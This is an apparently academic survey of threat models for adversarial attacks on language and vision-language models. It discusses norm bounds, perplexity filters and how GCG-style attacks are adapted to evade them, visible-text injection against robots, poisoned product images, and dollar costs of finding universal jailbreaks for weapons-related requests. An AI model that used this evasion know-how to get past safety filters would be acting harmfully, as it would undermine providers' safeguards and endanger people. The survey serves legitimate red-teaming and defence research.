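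The recipient is in the same position as the guards in Gilmer and colleagues' disguise example. In terms of their five action spaces, an outsider's picture usually has to be non-suspicious but does not have to be indistinguishable from another picture.

This gives the attacker a lot of freedom. They can start from a picture in which noise looks natural, such as a night scene, a grainy old print or a patterned fabric. They can crop it, recolour it or add a filter, as people do with their own photographs, or they can generate a new picture. A norm bound rules out much of this, even though the victim would have no reason to object to the resulting image.

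The bound is still a reasonable precaution for an attacker, or for a researcher who wants to show that an attack is possible. If the starting picture is ordinary and the change is tiny, the result will look ordinary too. When Schlarmann and Hein succeed at 1/255, nobody can object that the user would have noticed. But a failure at 1/255 does not show that the user is safe, because a real attacker could make a larger change to a more suitable picture.

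Papers on this setting sometimes use the stricter word for the weaker requirement. Zhang and colleagues formally require that an observer find the conversation indistinguishable from a reference the attacker chooses, such as a harmless conversation. For misinformation, they require only that the picture look like an ordinary one relevant to the topic. They also raised their usual limit on pixel changes from 8/255 to 32/255 for medicine boxes, because models are good at reading the print on them. Someone who carefully compared the altered photograph with the clean one might well notice changes that large, but a person who sees only the altered photograph can't make that comparison.

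Famous photographs come closest to a case where the victim has the original. Zhang and colleagues altered eight pictures of historical events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, so that models would call them fake. The attacker cannot switch to a more convenient picture, because the false claim is about that particular one, and anyone can look up an authentic copy. But most people know such photographs from many scans, crops and compressed versions, so a reader who noticed a slight difference in texture would probably attribute it to a poor copy.

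The case would be stronger if the attacker altered the victim's own pictures, perhaps by breaking into the service that stores them. Such an attacker would have good reason to keep the change very small, because the owner might remember the photograph or still have it on a phone. Bagdasaryan, Schlarmann and Hein, Bailey, and Shi do not study this case, since their attackers supply the picture themselves.

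### A product photograph

A seller who wants shopping assistants to favour its watch illustrates how these requirements work together. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks which of three luxury watches to buy, and the assistant recommends the attacker's choice, praising its style and build. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies a more ambitious merchant, who wants the assistant to buy an item that does not meet the shopper's criteria. The merchant controls their own product picture completely but cannot change the shop's code or anyone else's pictures. The study also assumes that the merchant knows the page layout, which it describes as a benchmark setting that may not match live shops.

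The shop's staff may check the photograph of the watch when the seller uploads it, and would probably reject a picture full of coloured static. The shopper may see it beside competing watches, and is unlikely to spend much on a watch whose picture looks smeared. Both expect some studio lighting and retouching, and neither has the seller's original file to compare it with.

The seller, by contrast, has that file and can take as many more photographs as they like. They can try different straps, backgrounds and lighting until they find a combination that looks attractive and also works on the assistant. They don't have to stay close to their first photograph.

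The picture's position on the page is a separate constraint. If the assistant reads screenshots, the watch picture is one rectangle among many, much like the fixed patch in Bailey and colleagues' experiment. That patch, a square covering 7% of the image, was enough to control LLaVA's answer, but its pixels could take any values. A seller would need a rectangle that controls the assistant and still looks like a watch. Bailey and colleagues tested patches and norm bounds separately, so their results do not show how hard that is.

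An investigator may also examine the picture after customers complain. Zhang and colleagues treat this investigator as the main observer in commercial fraud and say the seller needs plausible deniability. The picture has to look like a routine product photograph if it is all the investigator has.

Suppose instead that the seller used the manufacturer's stock photograph, so the auditor can obtain the original. Software can subtract one file from the other and will find a change of one brightness level as easily as a change of 30, so making the change too small for people to see doesn't protect the seller from this test. An innocent explanation for the difference might, because resizing, compression and retouching also alter pixels throughout a picture. To be deniable, the perturbation has to look like the result of ordinary editing, which being small does not guarantee.

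A shopper who compares the listings will see the photograph before they pay. If the shopper instead tells the assistant to order a watch and never opens the page, the seller has one fewer person to hide the attack from.

### Writing on the wall

Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, used visible instructions instead of hidden signals. They used VLMs to plan the actions of a household robot. Their attacker cannot speak to the robot, send it a prompt or touch it, but can write, stick or project words onto something it will see. One language model drafted short instructions in the style of signs and notices, and a second predicted how a robot would respond. The system used that prediction to improve the wording, then suggested where to place the text.

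They tested 3,957 harmful instructions across 544 simulated scenes in kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, and used GPT-4o to judge success. The attack succeeded 75% of the time on Qwen3-VL, 59% on GPT-4o and 21% on Claude 3.5, the most resistant of the six models. Success rates varied little by position, from 73.6% for walls to 75.2% for the floor. Visible writing could also disrupt a robot's legitimate work. GPT-4o's success rate in planning harmless tasks fell from 53% in normal conditions to 13% under attack. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

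In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues turned to hidden perturbations after visible words failed on their two models. The models in the robot study read well enough that visible words worked, and the attacker needed no access to their internals. If nobody will object to visible text, an attacker has little reason to prefer a perturbation, which takes more effort and may not work on an unfamiliar model.

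Nobody could have objected to the writing in this experiment, because the rooms were simulated and software overlaid the words on the robot's camera images. Li and colleagues leave tests with people present to future work. Their results are good evidence that the models obeyed visible writing, but do not show that the writing would have stayed up long enough to affect the robot in an occupied home.

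Li and colleagues say that the text is visually indistinguishable from harmless labels such as safety notices and sticky notes. They mean that it looks like other signs, which is again the weaker requirement that the input be non-suspicious. The text resembles those labels mainly in form, since about 39% of the harmful instructions concerned destroying objects and 34% concerned hurting people or animals. A resident who read such a notice in the kitchen would presumably take it down, however normal the lettering looked. A note that made the robot waste water or electricity might stay up longer, but only about 3% of the instructions were about wasting resources.

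Whether this attacker goes unnoticed therefore depends mostly on wording, place and timing. A sign in a busy kitchen has to make sense to the people who cook there. Words on the camera lens, one of the positions in the study, might be unreadable to anyone in the room. In a warehouse that is empty at night, the attacker could write almost anything on the wall if the robot reads it before the morning shift arrives.

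## The case for norm and fluency limits as a common measure

Few of the attackers described so far have a reason to keep every pixel value within 8 levels of an original, but a norm bound like this could still let researchers compare attacks and defences, whoever the attacker is and whether or not anybody is watching. Safety testers similarly crash cars at fixed speeds, although real accidents happen at all speeds, so that buyers can compare one car with another.

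### What a fixed limit makes possible

Suppose one attack fools a model 90% of the time and another 60%, but the first could change each pixel value by up to 64 levels and the second by only 4. We can't tell from these success rates which method is better. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) addressed this problem for image classifiers, using 15 attacks and 16 models, 14 of which had some kind of defence. It plotted how the share of test images a model still labelled correctly changed as the limit on the perturbation grew, and as the attacker took more steps or sent more queries.

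Dong and colleagues' results support using limits, but not a single standard limit. The ranking of two defences could reverse when the limit changed, so a paper that tested only at 8/255 might favour a defence that does worse than its rival at 4/255. They note that earlier papers had commonly drawn conclusions from one setting.

A limit also gives the designer of a defence a definite target, which matters most for proofs. A certified defence guarantees that no change within the limit will alter the model's answer, and proving this requires a mathematical definition of the permitted inputs. "Every image within 2/255 of this one" is a usable definition. Perceptual metrics such as LPIPS are attempts to get closer to "every image that a shopper would find ordinary", which is not itself usable in a proof. Training a network to provide such guarantees can reduce its accuracy on unaltered pictures.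 In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, a network trained to be provably robust at 2/255 labelled 66.3% of them correctly, against 92.6% for an ordinary network, though differences in network design may explain part of the gap.

Limits are also useful for studying the worst case. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) broke well-known attacks into components and recombined them into 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. They then defined a hypothetical attacker who always uses the most damaging of these attacks for a given budget, and ranked each attack by how close it came to matching that attacker. The ranking depended heavily on the dataset, the kind of limit and whether the model had been trained to resist attacks. They acknowledge a growing dispute about whether norms are meaningful, even for images, but used norms because existing attacks had converged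 on them.

The measurement argument is weaker for VLM jailbreaks than for classifiers. Classification tests need a limit on image changes to keep the correct label the same, but jailbreaks have no such label to preserve, so researchers can measure how often a model gives forbidden answers when the attacker may submit any image. A limit still helps them compare optimisers or find out how small a change can control a model. But if they want to know the worst a malicious user can do, they have to remove the limit.

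### Outside the limit

The main objection to these limits is that a defence tuned to one may give no protection against attacks outside it. The handwritten-digit classifier that Gilmer and colleagues broke by changing background pixels is an extreme example. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point about adversarial training, which mixes attacked examples into a model's training data. It describes this method as the strongest defence in several areas, but one that protects against only a narrow class of attacks.

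Dong and colleagues found some evidence on the other side. Adversarially trained models were the most robust in their benchmark, and part of this robustness carried over to threat models they had not been trained against. However, these threat models still used norm bounds. For example, a network trained against a cap on the change to each pixel might be tested against a cap on the total change. This is good evidence that robustness extends to similar limits, but it gives little reason to expect that a VLM trained to ignore pixel changes of 8 levels will also refuse a request written across the picture in large letters.

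A bounded result is misleading when a paper uses it to call a model secure. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by reporting the result as a measure of sensitivity and testing unbounded attacks separately.

### Fluency in place of the norm

Text has no brightness levels, so researchers who want a comparable limit for text attacks often use fluency, which they measure with perplexity. A language model assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

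perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

This is the same as multiplying the probabilities together, dividing 1 by the result and taking the *n*th root. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, the product is 0.01 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 100, or about 3.2. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing each token from three equally likely options. Four tokens with a probability of 0.001 each give a perplexity of 1,000.

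A prompt's perplexity depends on which model supplies the probabilities. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), attack papers typically score prompts with the model under attack, while defence papers more often score every prompt with one strong model. Two papers that both report a perplexity of 50 may therefore have measured different things.

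A perplexity limit tests whether a text resembles ordinary writing, without comparing it to an original as a norm bound does. This makes it closer to the requirement that an input be non-suspicious. But perplexity is a poor guide to what people notice. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a simple example, scored with the older model GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045, although a reader would hardly care.

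### Filters that look for gibberish

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published an attack called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). It adds a string of tokens to a forbidden request and repeatedly swaps tokens in the string, guided by the model's gradients, until the model is likely to comply. The string usually reads as gibberish, so its perplexity is high, and researchers soon proposed filters that flag such prompts.

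*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) found that prompts with adversarial suffixes had very high perplexity under GPT-2, but that a simple cut-off also flagged too many ordinary prompts. A small classifier trained on perplexity and length in tokens resolved the false alarms and caught most of the attacks in the paper's test set.

Jain and colleagues tested two filters. One scored the whole prompt, and the other scored it in windows of 10 tokens and rejected the prompt if any window scored too high. They set each threshold at the highest score in a standard collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed. The filter is clearly meant to catch optimised gibberish, while the model's own training is supposed to deal with harmful requests in plain English. Without a filter, GCG succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco,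 another open chat model. At most 1% of the attack prompts got past the whole-prompt filter on any model, and none got past the windowed one.

An attacker who knows about the filter can try to satisfy it. Jain and colleagues therefore changed the optimiser's objective to

total loss = (1 − *α*) × attack loss + *α* × perplexity loss

where a larger *α* puts more weight on fluency. With *α* at 0.1, the prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. Any larger weight made the attack ineffective. Shorter strings helped somewhat. A 10-token string jailbroke the model 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, compared with 32% and 17% for a 20-token string. Jain and colleagues contrast this with images, where they would expect an optimiser to meet both goals easily.

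The filters also flagged normal instructions. The whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%, rising to 16% when Guanaco supplied the probabilities. Jain and colleagues thought these rates would be too high if every flagged prompt were refused. They suggested using a flag to trigger further checks, or as one signal in a wider effort to find malicious users.

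Some benign text is hard to predict. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) mentions technical documents, multilingual text and specialist jargon. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) adds code, web addresses and mathematics. Google tested a perplexity filter on emails that Gemini had retrieved for a user, a case of third-party injection, and expected the filter to work only on attacks that people cannot read.

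Later attacks increasingly produce readable text. *GASP* (2024) trains a generator whose attack strings have consistently low perplexity. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), an attacker plants documents in the collection that a question-answering system searches, to degrade its answers without causing an outright refusal. The paper measures how well perplexity separates planted documents from clean ones. The probability that a random planted document had higher perplexity than a random clean one was 0.548 on one set of general questions and 0.760 on another, where 0.5 is chance level.

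The figure for financial questions was 0.197, because the planted documents were more fluent than the real ones. Their mean perplexity was 11.4, against 20.1 for genuine financial text. A filter could in principle reject text that is too fluent instead, but it would then remove some of the best legitimate documents.

Perplexity filters have nevertheless remained a standard test. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) includes one among the defences it attacks and sets its threshold in much the same way as Jain and colleagues did.

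### Who reads the prompt

The observer in all of these tests is software. Jain and colleagues state that people do not check what users send to language models, so an attacker gains little by making an attack invisible. Readability matters only because readable text tends to score well on the perplexity filter. If a provider replaced that filter with one that recognised harmful topics, a malicious user might do better with text no person could understand.

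People and software can also flag different text. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied attacks on language models that grade other models' answers. It used a perplexity test and also had 16 annotators, who knew about the possible attacks, look for manipulated answers. The annotators flagged between 95% and 100% of answers containing stock additions, such as an appeal to authority. A perplexity filter might miss these additions, which are presumably ordinary English. A subtler attack changed the instructions given to the model that wrote the answers. The annotators flagged 14% of the resulting answers, compared with 12% of unmanipulated answers.

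In third-party injection, both a filter and a person may see the attack, as when an email is filtered before its recipient opens it. Fluent text is more likely to get past the filter, but the recipient can then understand an instruction to forward their private files. The filter is more likely to catch gibberish, though a person might take it for a formatting error. A perplexity limit accounts only for the filter, and a test that enforces one may even push attackers towards wording that the recipient would recognise as an attack.

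### A threat model made of word counts

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko et al., 2024) turns the perplexity filter into a common measure. Its threat model requires a prompt to be fluent enough to pass a fixed filter and counts the computation the attacker uses to find it.

They objected to using a large language model to score fluency because scores from different models are not comparable, and it is hard to explain why a neural network assigns one phrase a lower probability than another. They used an N-gram model instead, which counts how often short sequences of tokens occur in a large collection of text, here about a trillion tokens. For sequences of two tokens, the probability of "tea" after "green" is roughly the number of times "green tea" occurs divided by the number of times "green" occurs. When a prompt scores badly, a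 researcher can look up which pairs were rare. The score stays the same whichever chatbot is under attack, the filter contains no neural network for an attacker to fool, and looking up counts takes very little compute.

The filter works on windows of 8 tokens. Boreiko and colleagues set its threshold at a perplexity of 38,276, which let 99.9% of natural text through. This number is much larger than those above, partly because a model that uses only neighbouring tokens predicts all text less well, and partly because the threshold is near the upper extreme for ordinary writing. It corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 1 in 38,000 per token. Since only the average counts, a window could pass with four fairly predictable tokens, at 1 in 100 each, and four with a probability of 1 in 14 million each.

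Attacks that ignored the filter almost always failed. PRS, which improves a prompt by random search, had an average success rate of 89% without the filter and 0% with it. GCG's success rate fell from 28% to about 1%. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted the attacks to search among prompts that would pass the filter.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
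| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |

The attacks ranked in the same order after adaptation as before. Attacks that optimise tokens directly also outperformed newer ones in which a language model writes the prompt. Successful prompts made heavy use of token pairs that are rare in or absent from ordinary text, including some typical of Reddit posts or code.

The middle column shows that a common limit makes a comparison fair only if each attack has a chance to adjust to it, as the attacks did here. A researcher who had applied the filter to finished prompts would have placed PRS below GCG and concluded that neither worked.

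At this threshold, the limit lowered the adapted attacks' success rates by only 7 and 4 percentage points. Jain and colleagues found a much larger drop, but they used a different filter and built fluency into the optimiser's objective, so the two results don't conflict. A filter that stops only one natural text in a thousand leaves attackers a great deal of room, and a stricter one would block more text from honest users. The N-gram limit works well as a measure of attacks, but it seems to offer little defence against anyone who knows it is there.

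### When the text is in a picture

A filter that scores only the typed prompt will miss words that an attacker puts into an image. The service would have to extract the text before it could apply a fluency limit. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends extracting text for filters in general, and the techniques it tests include converting text into images.

Perplexity would be awkward to measure on the extracted text. Ordinary pictures contain menus, price tags, product codes and screenshots of software, none of which resembles continuous prose. Extraction also introduces spelling errors, and the "goodd" example shows how much one wrong letter can raise the perplexity of a short text. A threshold set on typed prompts would probably produce many false alarms. Researchers could set a new one using text from ordinary pictures, but it would have to be looser,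 so it would exclude fewer attacks.

Norm and fluency limits might not exclude the common attacks at all. In attacks such as FigStep, the lettering is a readable request, which usually has low perplexity, and a norm bound doesn't apply to lettering. Such attacks can therefore meet both limits without being weakened.

Perplexity is undefined for the soft tokens that a VLM derives from an image, because language models assign probabilities only to tokens in their vocabulary. An attacker who wants to send a model something other than fluent text can therefore put it in the image and type an ordinary question beside it.

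Attacks are hard to compare across media when their limits use different units. Suppose a text attack under a perplexity limit and an image attack with pixel changes limited to 8/255 each succeed half the time. We can't convert brightness levels to perplexity, so we can't say which attacker had more freedom. If an attack combines words and pixels, a researcher has to choose a limit for each, and the choice may determine which method scores higher.

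### Counting the attacker's costs

A limit on the attacker's computation can apply to every medium, and real attackers have limited computation. Jain and colleagues proposed such a limit in 2023 to replace limits on the size of a change. They measured computation in model evaluations (the number of times the attacker runs a model) and allowed their attackers 513,000, the same number GCG had used. They estimated that such attacks need 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers, so a defence that increased the requirement further could be valuable even if a determined attacker could eventually break it. Boreiko and colleagues instead counted floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, because this count also reflects the model's size.

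Timm and colleagues, writing for the research organisation FAR.AI, express the cost in dollars. In July 2026 they tested hosted flagship models on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. They used 67 known techniques to assemble 1,000 jailbreaks at random and 500 with guidance from an experienced tester. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

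Their estimate assumes a thrifty attacker who tries random combinations one at a time. The attacker first tests each on 8 requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. The survivors face a longer test of 103 requests, and the search ends with the first one that works on at least 75%. The expected cost is roughly

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

with a correction that raises the figure when the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of each other.

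Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt costs 2 cents, one candidate in ten survives the short test, and one in fifty is universal. Each candidate takes 8 attempts, and those that survive take another 95, for an average of 17.5. Testing fifty candidates then takes 875 attempts and costs $17.50 before the correction.

The table gives the estimates for the two models on which the search succeeded.

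| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

An attacker who needs a universal jailbreak in only one domain, no matter which, could expect to pay about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for both is listed as over $14,200 in every domain. This figure is a statistical lower bound for an attacker who uses the same method. It reflects the extent of the test and is the same wherever no jailbreak was found, so it cannot be used to rank the models that passed.

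The dollar figures depend a good deal on how the hypothetical attacker behaves. An attacker who skipped the short test would pay $6,200 instead of $581 for a cyber jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Timm and colleagues varied the length of the short test from 1 to 30 requests, the median across domains ranged from $285 to $979 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from $122 to $323 for Grok 4.5. The order of the models never changed. The estimates are therefore more trustworthy for comparing models than as prices, and Timm and colleagues suggest that people without their software read them that way.

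The estimate covers payments for using the model but not the attacker's time, the skill needed to build the software or the accounts lost to bans. Skill matters, since the guided search found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 from half as many candidates as the random search, which found 63. The study also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. These cost more to run but can work on models that resist fixed prompts, so another method might succeed for less money even when the tested methods are expensive.

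A cost limit cannot do everything a norm bound can. Nobody can prove that no jailbreak costs less than $1,000, because that depends on what attackers discover next and what providers charge. A cost limit is also of little use for measuring third-party injection, where the attacker may have plenty of money but only one chance to get a picture past an honest user. An attacker can also always choose a different target. Jain and colleagues observe that someone who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals, which makes the jailbreak unnecessary. Still, a malicious user of a hosted service has to work within a budget but doesn't have to keep changes to an image within 8/255.

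### Attacks as training material

Researchers often justify work on jailbreaks by its value to defenders. If so, they may want to know which attacks help most in building a defence, and success rates are not necessarily a good guide. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, compared attacks' success rates with their usefulness for defence, using ten categories of text attack on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They measured how often each category succeeded against the undefended model, then built a defence from each category alone by placing examples of it in the model's prompt, and scored the defended model's safety from 0 to 1.

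The rankings by success rate and by value to the defence had a correlation of only 0.215, where 1 would mean the same order. Optimised strings of the GCG type had the highest success rate, at 62%, but came seventh in value to the defence. Roleplay prompts came second in value, though they never succeeded against the undefended model. A weak attack can evidently still supply useful examples, so a norm or fluency limit that lowers an attack's success rate doesn't necessarily make the attack less useful to defenders. Zhou and colleagues did not test this directly, since they used no images and did not vary any limit.

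The evidence for a weak relationship is fairly thin. With ten categories, a correlation of 0.215 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. The ranks also exaggerate some small differences, such as the one between the defences built from optimised strings (0.846) and from roleplay (0.890). And the defence only added examples to the prompt, so training the model on the same attacks might give a different order.

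A further experiment, on the model Ministral-3-8B, gave mixed results. A defence built from the two most successful attacks scored 0.572, below both the average of 0.618 for random pairs and the 0.854 for the best pair that Zhou and colleagues found. A defence built from the four most successful attacks scored 0.861, above the 0.534 for random choices but below the 0.940 for the best set they found.

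## How well image distance measures match human judgement

Papers that call a perturbation imperceptible often support the claim with a score from an image distance measure. Mia and Amini, for instance, reported SSIM and LPIPS scores for their jailbreak images but did not ask viewers about the images. How well such scores support the claim depends on how closely the measures match human judgement.

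These formulas compare an altered image with its original, so at best they predict whether a person could tell the two apart, not whether someone who sees only the altered image would find it suspicious.

### What the formulas compute

L2 distance works directly on pixel values. It subtracts one image from the other, squares each difference, adds up the squares and takes the square root:

L2 = √((*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²)

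Like PSNR, which expresses the same error in decibels, it ignores where in the picture the errors fall.

SSIM compares small patches. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, describe it as a comparison of luminance, contrast and structure in each patch, averaged over the whole image. For one pair of patches, the usual formula is

SSIM = (2*μ*₁*μ*₂ + *C*₁)(2*σ*₁₂ + *C*₂) / ((*μ*₁² + *μ*₂² + *C*₁)(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + *C*₂))

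where *μ* is a patch's average brightness, *σ*² is the variance of its pixel values, and *σ*₁₂ is the covariance, which is high when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1, and a patch scores close to −1 against its photographic negative if both have the same average brightness.

LPIPS compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each image. The network is usually an image classifier such as AlexNet. Each of its layers produces a grid, and each position in the grid holds a list of numbers, one for each pattern the layer has learned to detect. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, define the distance between an image *x* and a reference *x*₀ as

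*d*(*x*, *x*₀) = Σₗ (1 / *H*ₗ*W*ₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖*w*ₗ ⊙ (*y*ₗᵢⱼ − *y*⁰ₗᵢⱼ)‖²

Here *y*ₗᵢⱼ is the list at position *i*, *j* of layer *l*, scaled so that the squares of its entries sum to 1, and *y*⁰ₗᵢⱼ is the matching list for the reference. The formula subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each difference by a weight from *w*ₗ, squares the results and adds them up. It then averages over the *H*ₗ × *W*ₗ positions in each layer and sums over the layers.

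Suppose a layer detects only two patterns, and at one position the two images' scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With weights of 1 and 0.5, the weighted differences are −0.2 and 0.1, and their squares sum to 0.05. If the grid has 100 positions and the images match at all the others, this layer adds 0.05/100 = 0.0005 to the distance.

### A shift of one pixel

If a picture consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the stripes one pixel to the right turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. A person who looked at the two pictures in turn would see the same stripes.

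Swapping black and white in a fine checkerboard leaves it looking almost the same to a person, but produces the largest possible L2 distance. In a 336 by 336 colour image, all 338,688 values change by 255 levels, so the distance is about 148,000. A perturbation that moves every value by 8 levels gives a distance of about 4,700. SSIM also misjudges the checkerboards, because each patch becomes its own negative and scores close to −1.

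A small shift changes ordinary photographs less because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, but it still causes large differences along edges and in fine textures. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives figures for two 32-by-32-pixel photographs that earlier researchers had slightly shifted and rotated to fool a classifier. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, and at least one had moved by 87% of the full range. The original and altered versions of one photograph, which shows a horse, have an SSIM of only 0.36.

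Blurring causes the opposite error. Zhang and colleagues note that it changes a picture's appearance a lot but leaves it only a small L2 distance from the original.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

The shifted photographs show that a small norm is not necessary for two images to look alike. Sharif and colleagues then tested whether it is sufficient, in three online studies with 399 people. Each participant gave 25 small images one of ten labels. Some participants saw unaltered images, some images altered to fool only a neural network, and some images altered to mislead people as well. The table shows how often they chose the right label.

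| Limit on the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% of pixels in a handwritten digit | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 distance of 6 in a small photograph | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| No value changed by more than 0.1 of the range | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team edited each image by hand, changing as few pixels as possible, until it looked like another digit to both people and the network. For the photographs, an algorithm kept the perturbation within the same limit but raised SSIM in one version and lowered it in the other. Two changes of equal L2 size differed by 32 percentage points in how often people could still name the object.

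These limits are much looser than those in most work on VLMs. A tenth of the range is about 25 levels, three times the usual 8, and an L2 distance of 6 corresponds to a typical change of about 28 levels per value. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that tighter limits may make it impossible to mislead people. Their test is also lenient, since a person can notice heavy noise and still recognise a horse, so the 89% in the table doesn't show that those perturbations were invisible.

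SSIM does not reliably match human judgement either. When Sharif and colleagues put Daniel Craig's face on a photograph of Judi Dench, the result scored as more similar to the original (0.95) than a copy of the original with random noise did (0.87).

### Fitting a formula to human choices

Zhang and colleagues built LPIPS from human judgements of image similarity. They cut photographs into patches of 64 by 64 pixels and distorted each patch in two ways, for instance with noise, blur, compression or a small warp. Some of the distorted patches came from image-processing software, such as programs that sharpen video or add colour. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the original patch with both distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. They made about 484,000 choices and spent roughly three seconds on each.

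To fit LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and adjusted only the weights *w* (1,152 in the AlexNet version). For each example, they computed the distance from the original to each of the two distorted patches. A small additional network predicted from these distances how people would choose, and training adjusted the weights to improve that prediction. They did not allow negative weights, because a larger difference in some pattern should never make two images count as more similar. About half the weights ended up at zero.

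They then scored each measure by the share of people's choices it matched on new examples. A coin toss would score 50%.

| | All test sets | Noise, blur, warps and similar | Output of real software |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73.9% | 80.8% | 69.5% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 69.8% | 73.9% | 65.3% |
| AlexNet with equal weights | 68.9% | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% |
| L2 | 63.2% | 59.9% | 60.3% |

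LPIPS closes about three-fifths of the gap between L2's score and the human score. Most of the improvement comes from using a trained classifier, since AlexNet with equal weights already scores 68.9%. The fitted version also has an advantage in the middle column because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the same kinds of distortion.

People score only 73.9% because the score measures how often one person agrees with another, and people often disagree. If four in five people prefer one patch, two people chosen at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a formula that always picks the more popular patch scores 80%. A very good formula could therefore score higher than 73.9%.

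People made these choices between two distorted patches, and many of the distortions were easy to see. Someone who wants to hide a perturbation needs to know whether people can see any change at all. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this with a second test, in which people saw two patches briefly and said whether they were the same. Measures that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.928. But none of the distortions were optimised to fool a model.

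### Laidlaw's test on adversarial images

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) proposed replacing the norm bound with a cap on LPIPS distance, and tested whether LPIPS predicts which adversarial images people notice. They perturbed photographs from 100 ImageNet categories with seven attacks at three strengths each. Every attack targeted a classifier trained to resist it.

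Mechanical Turk workers saw the original and the altered photograph in random order, each for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen in between. They then said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. As a check, some pairs showed the same photograph twice, and workers said the photographs differed in 4.1% of these pairs.

| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
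|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound of 2, 4 or 8 levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 bound | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG compression data | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Slight warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD, with LPIPS capped at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA, with LPIPS capped at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The figures are the shares of pairs that workers called different. If workers wrongly said "different" 4.1% of the time when they saw no change, they saw one in about 3% of pairs at 2 levels, 7% at 4 levels and 36% at 8 levels. Workers therefore saw the change in a substantial minority of pairs at 8/255, the bound that many papers treat as imperceptible, even after a one-second look.

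Large recolouring was the most noticeable change in the study, but without the original to compare, it might be one of the least suspicious.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS, computed with AlexNet, and how often people noticed a change. The correlation is between averages for 21 combinations of attack and strength (seven attacks at three strengths each). For each combination, they compared the mean LPIPS distance of the image pairs with the share of those pairs that people called different.

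We can infer little about any single image from such a correlation. Suppose an attack adds the same LPIPS distance to a photograph of clear sky and one of gravel, and 70% of people notice the change in the sky but only 10% notice it in the gravel, an average of 40%. If stronger attacks raise both figures together, the average can follow LPIPS almost perfectly, even though an attacker could not use LPIPS to work out which photograph hides the change better. The study also deliberately covered a wide range of strengths, which tends to raise the correlation for any measure that increases with strength.

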